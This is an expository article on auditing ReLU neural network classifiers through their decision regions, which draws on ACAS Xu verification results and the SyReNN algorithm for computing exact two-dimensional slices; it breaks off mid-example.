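# Understanding neural network classifiers by the inputs they assign to each class, and finding unsafe behaviour without a prior safety specification

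## Classifiers as maps from inputs to classes

A classifier is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into two classes, and a network that reads handwritten digits sorts images into ten. The designers of a neural network classifier choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of writing the rule of assignment themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network classifies a set of example inputs well. The trained network gives an answer for every input of the right shape, including inputs unlike any of the examples, and nobody has looked at most of these answers.

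One way to study such a network is to pick a class and find all the inputs the network assigns to it. If those sets can be computed and drawn, a person who knows the application can look over the drawing and may notice a decision that seems unsafe, even though nobody had written a rule against it.

### Scores, classes and regions

A network with $n$ input numbers and $m$ classes is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$. It turns an input $x$ into $m$ scores, one per class, and the class of $x$ is the one with the highest score:

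$$c(x)=\arg\max_{k} f(x)_k .$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an input's label this way. Some networks instead assign the class with the lowest score, but flipping the signs of the last layer's weights and biases converts one convention into the other. The function $c$ is the *class map*.

The *decision region* of class $k$ is the set of inputs with $c(x)=k$. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the class changes. If the scores are continuous, two scores tie for the highest at these inputs. A fixed rule breaks ties, and the choice of rule rarely matters away from the boundary.

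A decision region is a special case of a *preimage*. The preimage of a set $Y$ of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into $Y$. If $Y$ is the set of outputs in which score $k$ is at least as large as every other score, then its preimage is the decision region of class $k$, including its boundary. *PREMAP* (2024), a framework for approximating preimages, uses this output set for a small vehicle-parking network with two inputs and four labels.

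In program analysis, a preimage is called a *weakest precondition*. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) apply this concept to neural networks in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*. They define a precondition for $Y$ as any set of inputs that all lead to $Y$, and the weakest precondition as the largest such set. The empty set is always a precondition, so a method can return a correct precondition that is useless. A computed set is an *under-approximation* if it lies inside the true region and an *over-approximation* if it contains that region.

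A *specification* requires every input that meets one condition to give an output that meets another. Sotoudeh and Thakur write it as a list of pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$, and the network meets it if $f(x)\in Y_i$ for every $x\in X_i$. Checking that all of $X$ receives class $k$ means checking that $X$ fits inside the decision region of $k$. *Local robustness* has this form. A network is locally robust at $x$, to distance $\delta$, if every input within $\delta$ of $x$ gets the same class as $x$. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a solver for proving such statements, measures distance coordinate by coordinate, so the set that must fit inside the region is a box around $x$.

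A solver of this sort takes a requirement and returns either a proof that the network meets it or a counterexample, so someone has to think of the requirement first. A person who has the input regions assigned to each class can examine them before deciding what to require.

### Why the regions have flat sides

Computing decision regions exactly would be hopeless for an arbitrary function. It is possible for a large class of networks because of the simplicity of their most common component, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

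$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. In a basic ReLU network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU to the result. The last layer takes weighted sums without a ReLU and outputs the scores.

Now fix, for every hidden unit, whether it is on (its sum is positive) or off. This record is an *activation pattern*. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the network collapses into a chain of affine maps, meaning maps of the form $x\mapsto Wx+b$. A chain of affine maps is itself one affine map. The condition that a given unit is on is then a linear inequality in $x$, because everything upstream of that unit is already affine. So the inputs that share a pattern fill a region cut out by finitely many flat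 surfaces, a convex polytope, which may be unbounded. With $N$ hidden units there are at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many such polytopes. They are the network's *linear regions*, and a function that divides up in this way is *piecewise-linear*. (The usual name says "linear" where "affine" would be stricter.)

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that convolution, max-pooling and batch-normalisation layers, all standard in image networks, keep a network piecewise-linear. They point out that the smooth function $x^2$ cannot be divided into linear pieces, because it curves everywhere.

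Inside one linear region, every score is an affine function of the input, so requiring score $k$ to exceed score $j$ adds one more linear inequality to those that define the region. The part of a decision region inside one linear region is therefore also a convex polytope, and the whole decision region is a union of finitely many such polytopes. This union need not be convex or connected.

### An example with one input

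Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, a paper about a tool for computing linear regions, use a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 2 .$$

We can turn $f$ into a classifier by assigning $x$ to class A when $f(x)$ exceeds $-0.5$ and to class B otherwise. This is the highest-score rule with score $f(x)$ for A and a constant score of $-0.5$ for B, with ties going to B. The hidden units switch at $x=0$ and $x=1$, which gives three linear regions.

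| Linear region | Units that are on | $f(x)$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $x$ | B up to $-0.5$, then A |
| $0$ to $1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $-x$ | A up to $0.5$, then B |
| $1$ to $2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $-1$ | B |

The output rises from $-1$ to $0$, falls back to $-1$ and stays there. Class A is the interval from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, which overlaps two linear regions. Class B consists of two separate intervals, from $-1$ to $-0.5$ and from $0.5$ to $2$. The decision boundary consists of the points $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and no hidden unit switches at either point. The interval from $-0.4$ to $0.4$ would be an under-approximation of A, and the interval from $-0.6$ to $0.6$ an over-approximation.

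Questions about the classifier can be answered by comparing intervals. The specification "every input between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ gets A" holds, but "every input above $0.4$ gets B" fails because $0.45$ gets A. At $x=0.2$ the classifier is locally robust to any distance below $0.3$. Testing a few points reveals much less. The classifier assigns B, A, B and B to $-1$, $0$, $1$ and $2$, and these results alone are compatible with an A region of almost any width up to 2.

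Suppose that $x$ measures temperature on some scale and that B means "open the valve". An engineer who expected the valve to open only in the heat would see from the map that it also opens in the cold, below $-0.5$. She could see this even if nobody had written the rule "the valve must stay shut in the cold". She would *flag* that piece of region B as suspect and might then ask for a *repair*, a change to the trained network's weights that makes it behave as required there.

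### ACAS Xu

The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers had computed a table of scores for possible manoeuvres, but at over 2 GB it was too large for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained networks to approximate it. Their final design has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading relative to one's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second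 and strong turns are 3. Sources differ on the hidden layers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report six layers of 45 units. *Reluplex* reports six layers with 300 units in total for the networks it verifies, which matches the six layers of 50 reported by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. Sotoudeh and Thakur write "five", but six is almost certainly right. The five may come from *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, in which Julian, Lopez and colleagues began with a five-layer baseline for an earlier, single large network before settling on six.

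Each of these networks has five inputs, so its class map cannot be drawn in full on a page. Researchers instead draw a *slice*, a low-dimensional part of the input space. They typically fix both speeds and the intruder's heading, vary the intruder's position, and colour each position by the advisory. Later sections explain how to compute such a picture exactly and describe the suspect advice found this way.

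### Three senses of understanding

Whether a class map helps someone understand a network depends on what "understand" means. They may want to *predict* which class the network will assign to an input, *audit* the network's decisions by judging whether the class assigned to each input is acceptable, or *explain* how the network computes its output in terms of weights and hidden units.

In the valve example, knowing that A runs from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ is enough for prediction. Asking whether the valve ought to open at $-0.8$ is auditing. An explanation would include how the units produce the score: $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ lowers it for negative $x$, and beyond $x=1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ cancels the slope of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the curve is flat there.

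Huang and colleagues make a related distinction when they define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. Certification happens before a product goes into use, when the manufacturer shows an authority that it meets a set of high-level requirements. Explanation happens whenever someone needs to account for the product's behaviour, for instance when investigating something unexpected. Auditing, as meant here, is close to certification but looser, since an auditor may recognise a fault without having a requirement to judge it against. "Explanation" can mean either showing what would have changed an outcome or showing how the network reached it. A person refused a loan may want to know which change in their circumstances would have altered the decision. A class map can answer that by showing which side of a boundary they fell on, but it doesn't show how the network reached the decision.

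### The case for the class map

A complete map from inputs to classes is arguably useful for both predicting and auditing a classifier's behaviour, as long as we consider only individual decisions, each assigning one input to one class, and ignore their later consequences.

1. The network affects the world only through the class it outputs.
2. A complete class map gives that class for every input in the domain.
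3. Predicting a decision requires knowing the class, and nothing else about the network.
4. Auditing a decision requires knowing the input, the class, and what would be acceptable in that situation. Of these, only the class comes from the network.

So a complete class map contains everything about the network that prediction and auditing of single decisions require.

The map gives the class for every input by definition, but a picture of the map can leave inputs out. *Reluplex* includes a coloured picture of ACAS Xu advisories in a head-on encounter and warns that it comes from a finite set of samples, so wrong advisories may exist between them. An exact slice has no such gaps, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the slice.

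The argument that the class map contains everything needed for prediction and auditing has a subtler weakness. The weights contain all of this too, since anyone can run the network on any input. If the argument were only about information, it would also support reading the weights. The class map is more useful than the weights only if its form is easier to understand. It groups infinitely many inputs into finitely many regions, which a person might be able to understand. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that a person can understand these regions, which is sometimes false.

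Boniol and colleagues built an exact class map of the ACAS Xu lookup tables (the tables themselves, not the networks) as a set of binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit of the input at a time and share repeated parts. Each advisory gets a logical condition that holds for exactly the table entries where that advisory is selected. They checked that no two conditions overlap and that the five together cover every entry. The diagram for one of the five tables has 483,638 nodes, even after reordering the bits nearly halved its size, so it is too large for a person to find an odd advisory by looking at it. The way to use it is to write a property and have a program search for violations, as Boniol and colleagues do, but this requires a specification in advance.

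A single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for an audit because it can hide large differences between classes. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the clear-of-conflict entries, but only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries that call for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent on turning advisories for their large single network, so the figures depend heavily on which networks and tables are compared, and Boniol and colleagues' paper is a preprint. Still, an average over all inputs would have hidden the gap they found, because clear-of-conflict states fill so much of the input space. An auditor wants to know where the network goes wrong, and *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) proposes a related check, which is to compute the preimage of a narrow band around a decision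 boundary, draw samples from it, and judge whether the uncertain classifications there are reasonable.

A map of a classifier's inputs and classes shows only single decisions, which is a limitation when one decision affects the next. In ACAS Xu, for example, the previous advisory helps to select which network runs next. Julian and colleagues measured how often the advice reverses direction during an encounter, and how often a clear-of-conflict message comes between two turning alerts. Each advisory in such a sequence might look acceptable by itself, so to find these faults an auditor needs the maps of all the networks and a model of how the aircraft move.

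### Objection: the scores matter too

The premise that the network affects the world only through its class is false for ACAS Xu as Julian and colleagues describe it. Sensors are imperfect, so the system does not work from one position of the intruder. It works from several possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and picks the advisory with the best weighted total score:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a).$$

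Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$. The class map does not determine this choice. For example, suppose two states are equally likely. If left scores 1 and right scores 0 in the first state, and left scores 0 and right scores 10 in the second, right has the higher total. If the scores are instead 10 and 0 in the first state, and 0 and 1 in the second, left has the higher total, although the class map still assigns left to the first state and right to the second. The system also combines scores when several intruders are near, so the class map does not determine the choice in that case either.

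This has caused trouble in practice. At one stage, Julian and colleagues had networks whose advisory plots matched the table's well, but simulated encounters had more reversals than they expected. The probability of a reversal was 0.0435 with the networks and 0.0270 with the table. They traced the problem to the online costs, which are adjustments the system makes to the scores before choosing an advisory. Their training method had rewarded the networks for widening the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so adjustments that shifted the table's choices barely shifted the networks' choices. After they retrained the networks to account for these adjustments, the probability fell to 0.0314. Comparing the original class maps would have given little sign of the defect, because it lay in the margins between scores.

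The argument holds again if we treat the whole rule as the classifier, from sensor data to final advisory, including any adjustments. The class map of that classifier contains everything needed to audit a single decision. Fixed adjustments to the scores make the map only slightly harder to draw. With weighted states, however, the map can't be drawn, because each input is a whole collection of states with their weights.

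Preimages are a less demanding compromise, since the output set can be defined by scores. In the valve example, the inputs with $f(x)$ above $-0.25$ run from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. These inputs clear the threshold by a comfortable margin. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) suggests using preimages for a similar purpose, to find which inputs lead to confident predictions. Some requirements depend on scores in ways that no class map could settle. For example, two of the ten properties that *Reluplex* checks on ACAS Xu concern the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. One requires the score to stay on the good side of a fixed threshold, and the other requires that it never be the worst of the five.

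### Objection: different networks, same map

A network with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When $x$ is positive, the second term is zero and the output is $x$. When $x$ is negative, the first term is zero and the output is $-(-x)=x$. The network therefore computes the same function as one with no hidden units that outputs its input. Applying the same classification rule to each network's output gives two classifiers with the same class map but different internal computations.

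Different networks often compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Equivalent networks can even differ in their number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a pair, one with a single hidden layer and one with two, using the identity $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\min(1,1-t)$. This identity implies, for example, that $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$.

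Researchers are still studying how far the function determines the weights, apart from swaps and rescalings. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no redundancy beyond these. Their experiments on freshly initialised networks suggest that such settings become rare as networks get deeper and common as they get wider. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes Rolnick and Kording's result that, under certain assumptions, the boundaries between linear regions determine the weights up to swaps and rescalings. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) makes a broader claim of the same kind in its title.

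These results only partly answer the objection. They start from the function with all its scores or from its linear regions, and a class map contains less information than either. For example, adding the same amount to every score leaves the class map unchanged. Even when the weights can be recovered, a list of them does not by itself explain anything.

The class map does not explain how a network computes its output. It is still enough for prediction and auditing, because two networks that agree on every input in the domain make the same decisions there. The internals matter when somebody changes the network. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives the same output as one that outputs $x$ directly. In the first, an engineer can double the weight on the second term and change the output for negative inputs only. The second has a single weight, and changing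 it alters the output for both positive and negative inputs. The same fault on the same map may therefore be easy to repair in one network and impossible to repair in the other without changing decisions that were fine.

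## Why safe behaviour is hard to specify in advance

An engineer can repair a fault only after somebody has recognised it as one. The established way to find faults in a trained network is to write down a requirement and run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network meets it. Verifiers have become good at checking requirements, but writing them is often much harder than it looks.

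### What a verifier takes and returns

To check a specification with input condition $X$ and output condition $Y$, a verifier searches for an input $x$ with

$$x\in X\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\notin Y .$$

An input in $X$ that violates the specification is a counterexample. A proof that none exists covers all of $X$, including inputs that nobody has tried. The verifier may also reach neither result, because it runs out of time or its approximations are too loose.

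A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, an overview of methods for certifying networks, shows how much a proof can leave unsaid. It has two inputs, four hidden units and two scores:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$
$$z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+3z_2),\qquad z_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1+2z_2),$$
$$y_1=z_3,\qquad y_2=-2z_3-z_4 .$$

The requirement is that $y_1\ge y_2$ whenever both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. We don't need a verifier to see that this holds. Because $z_3$ and $z_4$ are never negative, $y_1$ is at least zero and $y_2$ is at most zero.

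We can instead look at which inputs give each class. If $z_1$ or $z_2$ is positive, then $z_3$ is positive and class 1 has the higher score. $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both zero exactly when $x_1\le -|x_2|$, and there both scores are zero. So class 2 never has the higher score anywhere in the plane, and on a quarter of the square the class depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties. This is a defect if the classifier is meant to have two working classes, but the proof of $y_1\ge y_2$, though correct, does not reveal it.

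"Does every input in $X$ give an output in $Y$?" is a closed question, answered by yes or no, whereas "Which inputs give this class?" is an open question, answered by a region of the input space. Kwiatkowska and Zhang make a corresponding distinction between forward analysis, which starts from a set of inputs and checks the outputs, and backward analysis, which starts from a set of outputs and computes its preimage.

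### Why the conditions are hard to write

Suppose we want to require that a network recognise every image of a stop sign. We can easily state the output condition, which is that the class must be "stop sign". But nobody has a formula for the input condition, which must pick out, from all possible arrays of pixel values, exactly those that show a stop sign. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) describe this as the main difficulty with image classification. They treat human perception as a function from images to classes, which the network approximates from a finite set of labelled examples. A correct network would agree with that function, but the function exists only in people's judgements.

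*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who had a formula for which images show a stop sign could use it to recognise stop signs and would not need the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, likewise hold that writing a proper specification on the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the original problem. This argument is decisive against a complete specification but weaker against a partial one. It is easy to require that an entirely black image not count as a stop sign, and a list of such requirements might still be useful, but it is hard to know which ones to include.

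Engineers building conventional safety-critical software can usually start from a requirements document. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues note in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that networks learn only from examples, often without any high-level statement of requirements. The examples record what to do in particular situations but not why, so engineers may have no document to translate into conditions.

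A partial specification also covers only the cases its writers think of. In the valve example, rules about hot conditions would have missed the cold-weather fault. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar fault in a real system, a learned controller for network traffic that may cut its sending rate even when conditions are good. Rules about how the controller should respond to congestion would not catch this.

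Some requirements that are easy to state in English are hard to express numerically. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that should still be right when something hides the bird's beak. The beak lies at different pixels in every photograph, so no fixed condition on pixels captures this requirement. The languages for writing queries have also been an obstacle. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of the field's standard query language lacked a precise syntax and semantics and had limited expressive power. The new version is meant to fix all three problems, which would help people who already know what they want to require.

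### Local robustness as a substitute

Most work on verification gets round the problem by checking local robustness. In symbols, local robustness at $x$ to distance $\delta$ means

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;c(x')=c(x)\qquad\text{for all }x',$$

where $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input number. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a stricter version that puts the true label of $x$ in place of $c(x)$. The difference matters for a network that gives the same class to everything. Such a network passes the first version at every input and every distance, and it fails the stricter version wherever the true label is something else.

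Local robustness is attractive because a person only has to label one input and choose a distance, and the rest is mechanical. It also guards against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network reclassifies as green after a single pixel changes colour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes robustness against adversarial examples as the most studied property in the field.

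Choosing the distance brings back some of the difficulty of specifying safe behaviour. *Reluplex* reports tests of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At three of them, the network was robust out to 0.1, the largest distance tested. At another, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. The paper concludes that acceptable thresholds will have to be set individually for different inputs, and the verifier cannot do that.

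A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of inputs that somebody has already labelled. Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification" and show how little it can cover on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They take a test image of a 1 and find the training image closest to it, which is 0.5294 away. Then they alter that training image by only 0.2 and get the network to read it as an 8. Any box around the training image that the network classifies uniformly must therefore have a radius below 0.2, far too small to reach the test image. In their experiments, neighbourhoods of training images covered 0 per cent of the test images. (Specifications based on which hidden units are active, the subject of a later section, covered up to 84 per cent.)

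The zero result is partly due to how distance is measured. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns some dark pixels light, so two digits that look the same to a person can be very far apart by this measure. A measure closer to human perception would work better, but someone would first have to define it. Geng and colleagues ask, for instance, whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar.

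Local robustness can also be wrong inside the neighbourhoods it covers, because it requires a network to keep its class even when the true class has changed. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) start from an input on which a person and the network agree, alter it slightly, and compare the person's judgement of the altered input with the network's. They count the network as unsure if its highest score exceeds the others by no more than a set margin.

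| | Person is unsure | Person keeps the original class | Person sees another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network is unsure** | No error | Uncertainty example | Uncertainty example |
| **Network keeps the original class** | Adversarial example | No error | Invariant example |
| **Network changes class** | Adversarial example | Adversarial example | No error |

A local robustness check passes every case in the middle row, although only one of the row's three cells is free of error. An invariant example might be a handwritten 1 with a short stroke added at the top. A person now reads it as a 7, but the network still classifies it as a 1, and the check passes. If the network had correctly switched to 7, the check would have reported a violation. The "no error" in the bottom right cell is not certain either, because with three or more classes, the person and the network may both have moved from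 the original class to different ones. Xu and colleagues claim only that no obvious error can be inferred there.

The check agrees with human judgement only if a person would give the original class to every input in the box. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, with the user supplying a region in which every point must have the same class. The assumption is nearly always true for a very small region, but the guarantee then covers almost none of the input space. As the region grows, it eventually includes inputs whose true class is different.

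### Where specifications do exist: the ten ACAS Xu properties

Specifying safe behaviour in advance is still feasible for some systems. ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers already had a lookup table of what the networks should do. *Reluplex* checks ten properties of these networks. Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Property 3 requires it not to output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. Each property translates into ranges of numbers. For property 5, "near" means 250 to 400 feet away, and "from the left" means at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, with the intruder's heading almost exactly opposite to one's own.

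| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict stays on the good side of a threshold | Proof for 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | As for property 1 | Clear of conflict never scores worst | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | Proof for 42 networks |
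| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than own aircraft | Not clear of conflict | Proof for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proof for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proof for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Counterexample for 1 network |
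| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proof for 1 network |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proof for 1 network |

Checking Property 8 exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The proofs go further than simulations can, because they also cover the inputs between test points.

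The properties leave most of the input space unconstrained, though. Five of them (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) apply to the network used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and no time is left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Property 7 gives ranges for a whole input space, with distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The input conditions of the five properties together fill about 0.07 per cent of that volume. Property 5 fills only about six billionths of it, partly because it, like property 6, fixes the intruder's heading to within 0.005 radians. Volume is a crude measure, since much of the space is routine and some of it matters far more than the rest. Still, the network could give strange advice almost anywhere without violating any of the five. Property 7 does cover the whole input space of its network, but it was the one property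 for which the solver produced no answer at all.

The ten properties are also stand-ins for the actual goal, which is that the aircraft don't collide. *Reluplex* leaves for future work a proof that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

### Generating specifications automatically

Where people write too few requirements, software may be able to add more by deriving them from an older algorithm that experts already trust. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe how such algorithms behave, use clustering to find common patterns, and turn these into specifications. They applied this method to networks that choose the quality of streamed video and networks that control internet congestion, and the specifications exposed previously unknown vulnerabilities. The method needs a trustworthy reference, so it suits ACAS Xu,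 which has a lookup table, better than a task that no earlier program could do.

Jin and colleagues generate specifications from data instead. They train a decision tree, which splits the input space into boxes by testing one input value at a time. Every input in a box must get the class of most data points in that box. For numerical outputs, the rule requires the output to fall within a range around the average.

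The tree's rules were compared with experts' rules on a task with four inputs, predicting a wireless connection's speed from four earlier readings. The experts' rules were that a steady rise or fall continues and a stable speed stays stable. Precision here is the share of covered data points that obey the rules, and recall falls as more points lie outside every rule. The experts' rules had a precision of 90 per cent but a recall of only 39 per cent, while the tree's had a precision of 72 per cent and a recall of nearly 100 per cent. On the F1 score, which combines the two measures, the tree reached 84, the experts 54 and a plain grid of equal boxes 87. On a task with 78 inputs, detecting intrusions into a computer network, the tree's F1 score was 99.98, and the grid method did not finish in six hours. The experts could not write any rules for that task, or for another with 4,096 inputs. On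 that last task the tree's precision was only 43 per cent, so most of the data points its rules covered contradicted them.

Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each rule, but it is weaker than it sounds because a data point counts as an error only if it lies in the rule's box and breaks the rule. A box that holds 0.1 per cent of the data is therefore at least 99.9 per cent "accurate", even if every point in it contradicts the rule. This helps explain how the rules for the 4,096-input task could all pass their accuracy check.

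The majority vote is a bigger worry for safety. If a box contains a thousand ordinary cases and one dangerous case that needs a different class, the generated rule requires the ordinary class for all of them, and a network that handled the dangerous case correctly would fail verification. More generally, rules learned from data describe what usually happens, which may not be what ought to happen. They can still be useful for finding anomalies. When Jin and colleagues verified a small network against their rules, they found an input with steadily rising speeds for which the network predicted a sharp drop. This is a real fault, although the experts' rule about steady rises describes the same kind of mistake.

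Elboher and colleagues have a person state the requirement and use software to translate it into a query for an ordinary verifier. A language model extracts the object and the operation from a sentence such as the one about the bird's beak. A second model finds the object in a given photograph, and the user approves or rejects the location before the software writes the query. The language models extracted objects and operations correctly in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. Finding the object in bird photographs was much harder. The best single configuration succeeded in 55 per cent of cases, and at least one configuration succeeded in 83 per cent, so the user's check is essential. The resulting query still concerns only local robustness for one photograph, with the changes confined to the beak, and somebody still has to think of asking about beaks. Other researchers have trained detectors for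 input conditions such as a bend in the road, which would let a requirement cover many images at once.

### Having no rule and having no standard

"Finding unsafe behaviour without a specification" can mean that nobody wrote down a requirement beforehand, which is the usual situation. It could also mean that nobody has any standard for judging the behaviour, but then nobody could find unsafe behaviour, because calling a decision unsafe means judging it against some standard.

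The engineer who flags the cold-weather part of the valve's map already believed that the valve should stay shut in the cold, and seeing the map gave her a reason to say so. She can then write this as a specification, with the flagged interval as the input condition and "valve shut" as the output condition. A verifier can check every later version of the network against it. Inspecting a map can therefore help engineers write specifications, as well as find unsafe behaviour without one.

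Judging behaviour after the fact has its own risks, as property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks illustrates. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks, and the behaviour was then judged acceptable. *Reluplex* explains that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. That accounts for the behaviour but does not by itself show that it is safe, although the written rule may have been a mistake that the later judgement corrected. A person looking at a class map can likewise find a reason to accept whatever it shows. They can also miss a fault if they lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about collision avoidance, for example, would have no grounds for objecting to any of the colours.

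## Computing the exact class map on a two-dimensional slice

A person inspecting a class map can only object to what it shows, and a map built from sampled points may miss a small region. SyReNN, a tool by Sotoudeh and colleagues, avoids this problem on a two-dimensional slice by computing every linear region that the slice passes through. Comparing the affine functions in each region then gives the decision boundary.

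### Carrying a polygon through the layers

The user supplies a network and a convex polygon, which is given as a list of corners in counter-clockwise order. For ACAS Xu, the polygon could be a rectangle of distances and angles, with the intruder's heading and both speeds fixed. Each corner is a point in the full input space, so it has five coordinates for ACAS Xu and 784 for a 28-by-28 image, but the corners all lie in one plane.

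SyReNN keeps a collection of polygons, which at first holds only the one from the user, and works through the layers in order.

1. At a layer of weighted sums, it computes the sums at every corner and leaves the polygons uncut.
2. At a ReLU layer, it checks the sign of each unit's sum at each corner of a polygon. If no unit has a positive sum at one corner and a negative sum at another, the polygon goes on to the next layer uncut.
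3. If some unit does change sign, SyReNN cuts the polygon in two along the line where that unit's sum is zero. Both halves go back into the queue, and SyReNN checks each of them against all the units in the layer again.
4. After the last layer, the remaining polygons together fill the original one, and the network is affine on each of them.

Checking the corners is enough because each sum is an affine function on the polygon at that stage. Such a function takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so if it is nonnegative at every corner, it is nonnegative throughout the polygon.

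Cutting a polygon takes two short calculations. Suppose that a unit's sum $z$ is positive at corner $u$ and negative at the next corner $v$. The sum changes at a steady rate along the edge, so it reaches zero at

$$p=u+\frac{z(u)}{z(u)-z(v)}\,(v-u).$$

A straight line through the inside of a convex polygon crosses its outline exactly twice. SyReNN computes these two crossing points and makes them corners of both of the smaller polygons that the line creates. The same routine works for max-pooling and other piecewise-linear layers, but it needs a list of the flat surfaces where the layer switches from one linear function to another.

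Computing the class map takes one more step, comparing the scores on each finished polygon. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, find the part of each polygon where score $k$ is highest. Together, these parts form the decision region of class $k$ within the slice. Within each polygon, the boundary between two classes is a single straight segment.

### An example on a square

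Take all inputs with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, and a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1).$$

Class 1 has the score $h_1+h_2$ and class 2 has the constant score 0.5, so an input gets class 1 when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 0.5 and class 2 otherwise.

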